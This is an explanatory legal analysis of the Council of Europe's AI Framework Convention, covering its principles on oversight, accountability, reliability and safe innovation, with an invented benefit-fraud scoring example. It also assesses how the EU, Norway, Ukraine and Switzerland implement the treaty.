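Human oversight is one form of oversight, and under paragraph 65 Parties are only "encouraged" to provide for it. Paragraph 103, on Article 15, is more demanding for systems that take or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights. Safeguards for these systems should include human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it cannot override, and the people overseeing it need the competence, training and authority to do so.

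Article 26 requires each Party to have one or more independent bodies that oversee compliance with the Convention, in addition to the oversight required by Article 8. For example, a nurse who checks a system's advice on which patients to treat first is exercising oversight under Article 8. An authority that checks whether hospitals give nurses time to do this could be the body required by Article 26.

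The December draft contained a bracketed article that would have made protecting whistleblowers a separate duty, but in the final version it is only "one option, in some cases" (paragraph 64). Governments should take the option seriously, because employees often learn of a fault long before any regulator does.

The clearest sign of failure under Article 8 is that an agency cannot say which AI systems it uses. Another sign is a letter that gives every rejected applicant the same vague reasons.

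### Accountability and responsibility (Article 9)

Article 9 requires each Party to ensure "accountability and responsibility" when AI activities harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Stoyanova wonders why the text needs both words, since accountability is normally the broader and vaguer of the two. The French version refers to an obligation to *rendre des comptes* (give an account) and to *assumer la responsabilité* (bear responsibility), which suggests that the two words cover different duties, one to explain what happened and the other to face the consequences.

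Paragraph 68 calls for clear lines of responsibility, so that people can trace actions and decisions back to "specific individuals or entities". This is hard because several parties usually help make an AI system. Suppose a city buys a tool for detecting benefit fraud from a company that built it on another company's model. After an update, the tool starts flagging innocent people. The city blames the supplier, the supplier blames the model, and the model's developer replies that it never approved this use. To prevent such disputes, the city could name an official responsible for the tool, keep a record of each version and require the supplier to report changes. Several parties may share responsibility, as long as the victim can hold someone to account.

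Each Party may choose the legal form. Paragraph 66 mentions civil, criminal and other liability, court and administrative measures, procedures for contesting official decisions, and specific duties for operators. A Party may require victims to prove negligence, or it may make the operator pay regardless of fault. Requiring proof of negligence works only if victims can get the evidence, which is as hard here as in discrimination cases.

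According to paragraph 70, the principle also requires those responsible for AI systems to consider the risks and take steps to prevent or reduce them before harm occurs. This stretches the wording of Article 9, which refers only to impacts "resulting from" AI activities. It makes little practical difference, however, because Article 16 requires measures to prevent and mitigate risks anyway. A Party that offers only compensation after the event would not meet the requirements of the treaty as a whole.

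The January draft also required "legal liability", but only for "unlawful harm or damage" to human rights. The July draft dropped liability and referred to "violations". In December the negotiators were still choosing between "violations" and the broader "adverse impacts", and considering whether Parties need only "seek" to ensure accountability. They chose "adverse impacts" and required Parties to ensure accountability. A Party must therefore make someone answerable for more kinds of harm than under the first drafts, but it need not always do so through a lawsuit.

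Accountability depends on transparency (paragraph 69). If the city in the example kept no record of which version it was using, a court could not tell whether the update caused the false accusations. A reviewer should suspect a breach of Article 9 when officials say "the system decided" and nobody can overrule it, or when every contract in the chain disclaims liability and the law gives the victim no claim against anyone.

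### Information, complaints and notice (Articles 14 and 15)

Articles 14 and 15, in the next chapter of the Convention, turn these two principles into more specific duties. Each has its own conditions.

| What a Party must provide | When |
|---|---|
| Accessible and effective remedies, 14(1) | For violations of human rights, to the extent that its international obligations require remedies |
| Documentation of the system and its use, for authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", the people affected, 14(2)(a) | The system could "significantly affect" human rights |
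| Enough of that information to contest a decision, 14(2)(b) | The system made or "substantially informed" the decision |
| An effective possibility to complain to the competent authorities, 14(2)(c) | No separate threshold |
| Effective procedural safeguards, 15(1) | The system "significantly impacts upon" the enjoyment of human rights |
| Notice that one is dealing with a machine, 15(2) | "As appropriate for the context"; a Party need only "seek to ensure" it |

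Article 14(2)(b) covers the information documented under 14(2)(a), so a person who wants to contest a decision has to meet both thresholds. Parties decide what "significantly" and "substantially" mean, in line with their human rights law (paragraphs 101 and 102). If a government leaves this to each agency, the agency will decide whether it owes any information to the people who contest its decisions. Governments would do better to settle the main cases in advance, for example by specifying that decisions on asylum, detention and welfare always count as significant.

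Stoyanova objects that these thresholds create two classes of harm, normal and significant, whereas human rights law requires remedies for both. Her criticism is strongest on information and safeguards, because the duty to provide remedies in Article 14(1) has no such threshold and Article 21 preserves people's existing rights. But someone with a small claim may be unable to prove it without the information that Article 14 reserves for more serious cases.

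The duty of notice has a different gap. It protects people "interacting with" a system, such as users of a chatbot on a government website, but does not clearly cover a job applicant whose CV a program rejects, because the applicant never deals with the program. Under paragraph 58, however, transparency should include telling people about the automation used in "consequential decisions". A Party can therefore require this notice in its rules under Article 8, and it should, since people cannot contest the use of a system they don't know about.

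Notice is unnecessary where the use of AI is obvious, and the duty is not meant to cover cases where notice would defeat the purpose of using the system, as in some police work (paragraph 104). The December draft included an option to limit notice to systems that inform or take decisions affecting human rights. The negotiators dropped that option, so even a trivial conversation with an AI system can require notice.

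Paragraph 100 adds that effective redress may sometimes include complaints by public interest organisations. This would help when each victim has lost too little to act alone.

### Reliability (Article 12)

Article 12 changed more than the other three. The Council of Europe's March 2024 draft already had almost the final wording.

| Version | Title | Duty | Requirements mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
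| January 2023 | Principle of Safety | Ensure that requirements are in place | Safety, security, data quality, data integrity, data security, cybersecurity, robustness |
| July 2023 | Safety, security and robustness | Take appropriate measures to ensure the same | The same, plus performance |
| December 2023 | Reliability and trust | Not agreed: either ensure requirements or promote reliability, safety, validity and trust | A longer list, adding accuracy, quality and governance |
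| March 2024 and final text | Reliability | Take measures, as appropriate, to promote reliability and trust in outputs | Quality and security, which the measures "could include" |

The final article does not mention safety, and reliability is not a substitute for it. A video app that consistently recommends self-harm content to depressed teenagers is reliable in the sense that it works as built. The December draft also contained an article on preserving health and, in brackets, the environment. The final treaty has no such article, but its preamble mentions both, and Article 19 includes environmental implications among the matters for public discussion.

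Parties must prevent and mitigate risks to human rights under Article 16, so the Convention still covers a dangerous medical system. But the negotiators removed the duty to set minimum requirements for robustness or cybersecurity as such. Paragraph 85 of the commentary still lists safety, robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity among the things measures should address, but the commentary cannot restore that duty.

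The drafters expected Parties to implement much of Article 12 through technical standards, which are agreed specifications for how to build, test or document a product. Assurance means checking a system and producing evidence that it deserves trust, for instance through an independent audit. It can also address open-ended risks for which no precise rule exists (paragraph 89). A Party could satisfy Article 12 by requiring public bodies to buy only systems tested against a recognised standard, by supporting independent test laboratories or by applying existing product rules to AI.

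Paragraph 87 adds that systems should be "secure and safe by design", which means treating security and safety as core requirements throughout a system's life. For example, the developer of a chatbot that answers questions about people's pensions could give it access only to the record of the person who has logged in. This is safer than giving it access to every record and instructing it never to reveal other people's, because a user could trick it into revealing them.

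Stoyanova notes the political criticism that standards hand rule-making to private or unrepresentative bodies, and argues that people must be able to challenge the presumption that a system meeting a standard complies with the law. A certificate that no one can question or withdraw is poor evidence of reliability. She derives the right to challenge from a duty to ensure adequate quality and security, but Article 12 does not go that far. Her argument has better support in the commentary, under which standards should come from a transparent and inclusive process (paragraph 86) and measures may include reliable information about whether companies follow them in practice (paragraph 88).

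On "trust in their outputs", the commentary refers to "justified" trust, so a publicity campaign for an untested system would work against the principle. Because the obligation in Article 12 is so weak, a reviewer will rarely be able to prove a breach. The most likely case is a government that knows a public system keeps making serious errors but neither tests nor repairs it.

### Safe innovation (Article 13)

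Article 13 calls on Parties to enable "controlled environments" in which developers can build and test AI systems under official supervision. The best-known form is the regulatory sandbox. For example, a start-up might test a diagnostic tool in two hospitals for six months, with the health regulator watching and able to stop the trial. Paragraph 92 also mentions special guidance and no-action letters, in which a regulator states that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a described activity.

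Paragraph 93 lists the expected benefits. Developers may find problems before a wide release, and regulators may learn how a technology works and which rules suit it. Companies gain legal certainty, which matters most to small firms without large legal departments, and the public may gain confidence. These benefits are plausible, but the paragraph offers no evidence for them. It also describes sandboxes or informal guidance as providing "an environment that simulates real-world conditions". A sandbox can do that, but a no-action letter has to rest on tests done elsewhere.

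The January 2023 draft required Parties to "provide for" environments for testing AI systems. The July draft kept the duty and made its purpose the avoidance of harm from testing. By December, the negotiators had introduced the wording that Parties are "called upon" to do this, and the final text puts fostering innovation first, "while avoiding adverse impacts". A Party that sets up a sandbox decides which sectors it covers, who may enter and which rules the regulator may relax.

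The Convention generally exempts research on systems not yet available for use, but this exemption is "without prejudice" to Article 13, so a sandbox can host unreleased systems. If a trial could interfere with people's rights, as a live test on patients or welfare claimants could, the exemption ends and the rest of the Convention applies. Under paragraph 34, systems released after research must in principle also comply with the Convention "in regard to their design and development". Developers who expect to release a system should therefore keep proper records from the beginning, even while their research is exempt.

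A Party does not have to set up a sandbox, but it can fall short of Article 13 by running one badly. This could happen if test subjects do not know they are part of an experiment, nobody can stop a harmful trial, or companies stay in the sandbox for years to avoid the ordinary rules.

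## Judging whether a state has put the principles into effect

The Convention binds states, so an assessor has to judge a country's laws and authorities as a whole. Following one AI system through them is a good first step because it shows which rules work when someone needs them.

### An invented example: fraud scores for benefit claimants

Suppose a city uses an AI system to score 10,000 benefit claimants for signs of fraud, and investigators look into everyone it flags. Group A has 8,000 claimants, and group B, an ethnic minority, has 2,000. In each group, 2% are committing fraud. The system flags 80% of those committing fraud in both groups, but it also wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in group A and 15% in group B.

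| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Committing fraud (2%) | 160 | 40 |
| Fraud cases flagged (80%) | 128 | 32 |
| Honest claimants | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Honest claimants flagged (5% and 15%) | 392 | 294 |
| All flags | 520 | 326 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 25% | about 10% |

An honest member of group B is three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest member of group A. Group B makes up 20% of the claimants but 43% of the honest claimants flagged.

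The supplier could describe the same system very favourably, because it catches fraud equally well in both groups and classifies 93% of claimants correctly. The overall figure is nearly useless, since a program that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly. Still, the city has a real reason to use the system. It finds 160 cases of fraud among the 846 claimants it flags, whereas investigators who picked 846 claimants at random would find about 17.

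A real assessor would not have such complete figures. The city investigates only the people the system flags, so it does not know how much fraud it misses. To find out, it would have to investigate a random sample of the others, and a sample of 1,000 would reveal only about four cases. False flags are easier to measure, because the investigations show which of the flagged people were honest. But to compare the groups, the city has to know or estimate which group each person belongs to.

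The city is a public authority, so the whole Convention covers its system. The table applies the seven principles to that system. The third column lists gaps that would probably put the state in breach, and the fourth lists shortcomings that probably would not.

| Principle | Evidence to ask for | Probable breach | Merely disappointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity and autonomy (7) | Cases in which staff overruled the score after hearing the claimant | No rule stops the city from cutting benefits on the score alone | Claimants cannot refuse scoring |
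| Transparency and oversight (8) | Records of the system, test results, a letter to a flagged claimant | No rule requires records or lets an auditor examine the system | The city keeps its exact formula secret |
| Accountability (9) | The name of the official responsible, the supplier's contract, a log of versions | A wrongly accused person has no claim against anyone | Claimants must prove negligence, but can get the evidence |
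| Equality (10) | False flags by group; programmes against inequality | Nobody has to check for unequal treatment, or the state has only a ban on discrimination | The disparity persists while the city carries out a serious plan to reduce it |
| Privacy (11) | A list of the data used, the legal basis, a regulator's inspection report | Data protection law exempts fraud detection entirely | One leak, which the regulator investigates |
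| Reliability (12) | Error rates in real use, and what the city did about them | The state knows of serious errors and does nothing (hard to prove) | No certificate under a technical standard |
| Safe innovation (13) | For a trial, the plan and the conditions for stopping it | A supervised trial cuts people's benefits and nobody can stop it | The state has no sandbox |

The gap between 5% and 15% may be unlawful discrimination by the city, because many legal systems prohibit a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. But it does not prove that the state has breached the Convention. That depends on how the state's rules and authorities deal with the disparity. If national rules require tests by group and an equality body intervenes when the city skips them, the state's measures are working even though the city broke the rules. If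 the disparity comes to light only because a journalist obtains the data, and no authority can act on it, the state has probably failed to meet its obligations under Article 10(1).

### The risk assessment that Article 16 requires

Article 16 of the Council of Europe treaty requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, taking the seven principles into account. These measures must:

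- consider the system's context and intended use, and how severe and probable the harm is;
- apply repeatedly throughout the system's life, with monitoring for harm;
- include documentation of the risks, the impacts and how those responsible manage them;
- consider the views of people whose rights are at stake, where appropriate;
- require tests before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate.

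The Convention does not qualify its monitoring and documentation requirements with the words "where appropriate", so an assessor should ask for those records first. According to paragraph 107 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, a Party may sort systems into risk categories by law, leave the assessment to those who run the systems, or require assessments only for certain types of system. A state that requires assessments only for policing and health systems, for example, would have to explain why it left out welfare.

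The Council of Europe has its own method for such assessments, called HUDERIA. The Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and a first set of detailed materials in February 2026. The latest version, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), combines the two.

The assessment team starts with an analysis of the system's context, describing the system, the people it may affect and the conditions that make harm more likely. It then rates each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects and for how long), its reversibility and its probability. In the city, the harm depends largely on what happens after someone is flagged. If a caseworker only rereads the file, most of the 686 honest people will never notice. If the city stops payments until the investigation ends, some of them may lose their homes, and paying the money later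 will not reverse that harm.

The team also answers "zero questions" about whether anyone should build or use the system at all. One is whether existing methods would solve the problem better, so the city should compare its system with alternatives such as checking claims against payroll records. A low-risk system needs no further work. For riskier systems, the team can consult the people affected before it assesses the harms in detail and writes a plan to deal with them.

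The plan follows an order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, compensate them. The city could avoid the worst harm by never stopping a payment solely because of a flag. It could reduce false flags by finding out which factors single out group B. If it had already stopped payments wrongly, it would have to restore them and perhaps pay compensation.

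HUDERIA has no formula for combining the four ratings and no threshold for unacceptable risk, so two cities could assess the same system honestly and reach different decisions. The April 2026 edition also lacked guidance on roles and responsibilities and materials for consulting people, both of which the Council of Europe planned to develop during 2026.

The HUDERIA method is not binding, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the Convention. A state may use another method without breaching Article 16, and a completed HUDERIA assessment does not prove compliance. An assessor should compare the state's method with the list in Article 16 and ask for an example of an assessment that changed or stopped a project.

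### Private companies and the declarations

A city that hires a contractor to run its AI system must still follow the principles. An insurer that uses the same software to screen its own customers' claims might not have to, depending on the country. According to the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's database, three signatories had declared by 23 October 2026 how they would deal with such companies.

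Norway declared in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention, which include the principles, to private actors. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures", but did not specify them. When the EU ratified in May 2026, it declared that it would use its AI Act to apply the same chapters to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It added that other EU law may contribute. The EU's wording does not clearly cover a European company that develops a system only for export. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify before making their declarations.

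Critics object that this choice weakens the principles. Private companies build most AI systems and use them in decisions about people's jobs, loans and homes. If a state can replace the principles with measures of its own choosing for these companies, the treaty guarantees little where many people encounter AI.

The drafters reply in paragraphs 29 and 30 of the Explanatory Report that the duty to address private-sector risks is itself binding, and that a state does not fulfil it merely by acknowledging the risks. The state must have measures that serve the Convention's purpose, though these may be administrative or voluntary. It may not use its choice of approach to limit its other human rights obligations, and its declaration makes that choice public. The drafters also expect states that do not apply the principles to private actors to develop their approach over time.

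This is a good answer to the charge that companies escape altogether. But it does not settle what counts as "appropriate", and once a state has chosen other measures, an assessor can no longer just hold companies to the principles. The drafters' expectation also does not oblige anyone to make progress, and a state could even reverse its progress, since parties may amend their declarations at any time.

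The objection is weaker for states subject to the European Court of Human Rights, such as Ukraine, because they must already protect people from some serious harms by private companies. An assessor should still ask Ukraine which measures it means, and check whether they let the insurer's customer find out that software rejected her claim and contest the decision, and whether they let an authority examine the error rates.

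### Whether the AI Act is enough for the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, said in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) that the EU should implement the Convention exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Commission listed equality, data protection, reliability, transparency and accountability among the subjects the Act already covers.

That is broadly true of high-risk systems. The city's fraud score would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The Act requires much less of other systems. European Parliament Research's overview *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the lowest risk level as "not regulated". Software that prices car insurance is a useful test, because the high-risk list includes life and health insurance but not car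 insurance.

| Principle | What the AI Act provides outside the high-risk class | What other EU law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and autonomy | Bans on certain practices, such as some harmful manipulation | Consumer law |
| Transparency and oversight | Notice that one is dealing with a chatbot; marking of AI-generated content; staff training in AI | Information about some automated decisions under the GDPR |
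| Accountability | Complaints to an authority about breaches of the Act | Data protection claims; otherwise mostly national liability law |
| Equality | No general duty to test for bias | Equality law, with gaps |
| Privacy | Very little | The GDPR |
| Reliability | Voluntary codes | Safety and cybersecurity rules for some products |
| Safe innovation | Regulatory sandboxes, at least one per member state by August 2027 | Little that is general |

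A Party may regulate less where the risk is lower, so a gap in the AI Act does not by itself breach the Convention. But the Act identifies most high-risk systems by a list of uses, and a use missing from the list can still do serious harm. The GDPR covers much of what the Convention requires on privacy and some of what it requires on transparency, while the Convention requires little on reliability.

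The clearest gap is in equality. EU law prohibits discrimination in access to goods and services on grounds of sex and ethnic origin, but its directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment. If the insurer's software charged members of a religious minority more, those customers would often have to rely on national law, which the EU's declaration does not mention. An assessor should therefore also ask the EU about the member states' laws.

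The timetable is also a problem. The amending regulation dates from 8 July 2026, less than two months after the EU ratified the Convention, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the new dates in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the city's fraud score, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

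One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

If the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the earliest possible date, it would bind the EU for eight months before the AI Act's main duties applied to the city's system. This gap would not automatically be a breach, because data protection and equality law already apply. But under Article 8 the EU must ensure that requirements "are in place", and it could not cite duties that had yet to take effect. Since August 2026, national authorities have had powers to enforce the parts of the Act already in force, but Data Protection Report notes that enforcement also depends on member states having set up those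 authorities.

Other amendments help the EU's case. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. This closes one gap in protecting dignity and privacy. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Without data on ethnic origin, the city might never discover that it wrongly flags honest people in group B at three times the rate in group A.

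### Switzerland's review of its own law

Switzerland's 2025 legal analysis examined what the Convention and the AI Act require and looked at selected areas of Swiss law, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Based on this and two other studies, the Swiss government decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the Convention and change the law where necessary.

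The planned contents of the draft act are the best guide to where the government sees gaps. The act will contain rules on transparency (Article 8 of the Convention), non-discrimination (Article 10), data protection (Article 11), risk assessment (Article 16) and supervision (Articles 8 and 26).

The Swiss constitution bans discrimination, but the ban mainly binds the state, and Switzerland has no general law against discrimination by private companies. Its data protection act requires notice of important decisions that are fully automated. A federal agency that uses a fraud score could avoid that duty by having an official make the final decision, even if the official nearly always followed the score.

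The list does not include dignity, accountability, reliability or safe innovation. The omission doesn't prove that Swiss law is adequate on those points, because the government also plans non-binding measures such as guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments. These could satisfy Article 12, which only requires a Party to promote reliability, but they would not be enough for Article 9, on accountability. Switzerland would also have to show that its existing liability and administrative law makes someone answerable for harm.

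According to a progress report of 28 October 2026, Switzerland will hold the public consultation on its draft act in spring 2027, more than two years after deciding to ratify the convention. So far its communications office has produced a survey of AI measures across the federal administration and a guide that helps companies and associations write their own codes of conduct, but neither imposes any duties. Switzerland has also not yet declared whether it will apply the principles to private actors.

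### Who checks

Article 26 requires the independent bodies that oversee compliance in each country to have enough powers, expertise and resources. A Party can give this task to existing data protection or equality authorities. Paragraph 142 of the Council of Europe's commentary also allows oversight functions within government bodies, if they are separate enough from those they oversee. An assessor should ask whether the body could examine the city's system without the city's permission, and what it could do if the city ignored its findings.

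Each Party must also report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that (Article 24). If the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the first reports would be due by 1 April 2029. Reports must cover the public and private sectors, so Ukraine would have to describe its "other appropriate measures" once it became a Party. The Conference will decide on the format, and it should ask for examples of enforcement and results from real systems as well as a list of laws, because a list alone would show little about how the laws work.

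The Conference consists of the Parties' own representatives. Under Article 23 it can recommend how to interpret the Convention, and Parties should take its recommendations into account in good faith, but it cannot order a state to change its law. Paragraph 131 of the Explanatory Report suggests that the Conference can meet only at the request of the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties. But the treaty, which prevails over the report, also lets the Council of Europe's Secretary General convene it "whenever necessary".

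The Convention sets up no court and gives individuals no international complaint procedure. Parties must settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means (Article 29). A wrongly accused claimant in group B would have to use national remedies first. In a state bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, she could then apply to the court in Strasbourg, which would decide whether the state had violated her rights under that treaty, not whether it had complied with the AI Convention. The EU's Court of Justice could interpret the AI Convention, because treaties that the EU concludes become part of EU law.
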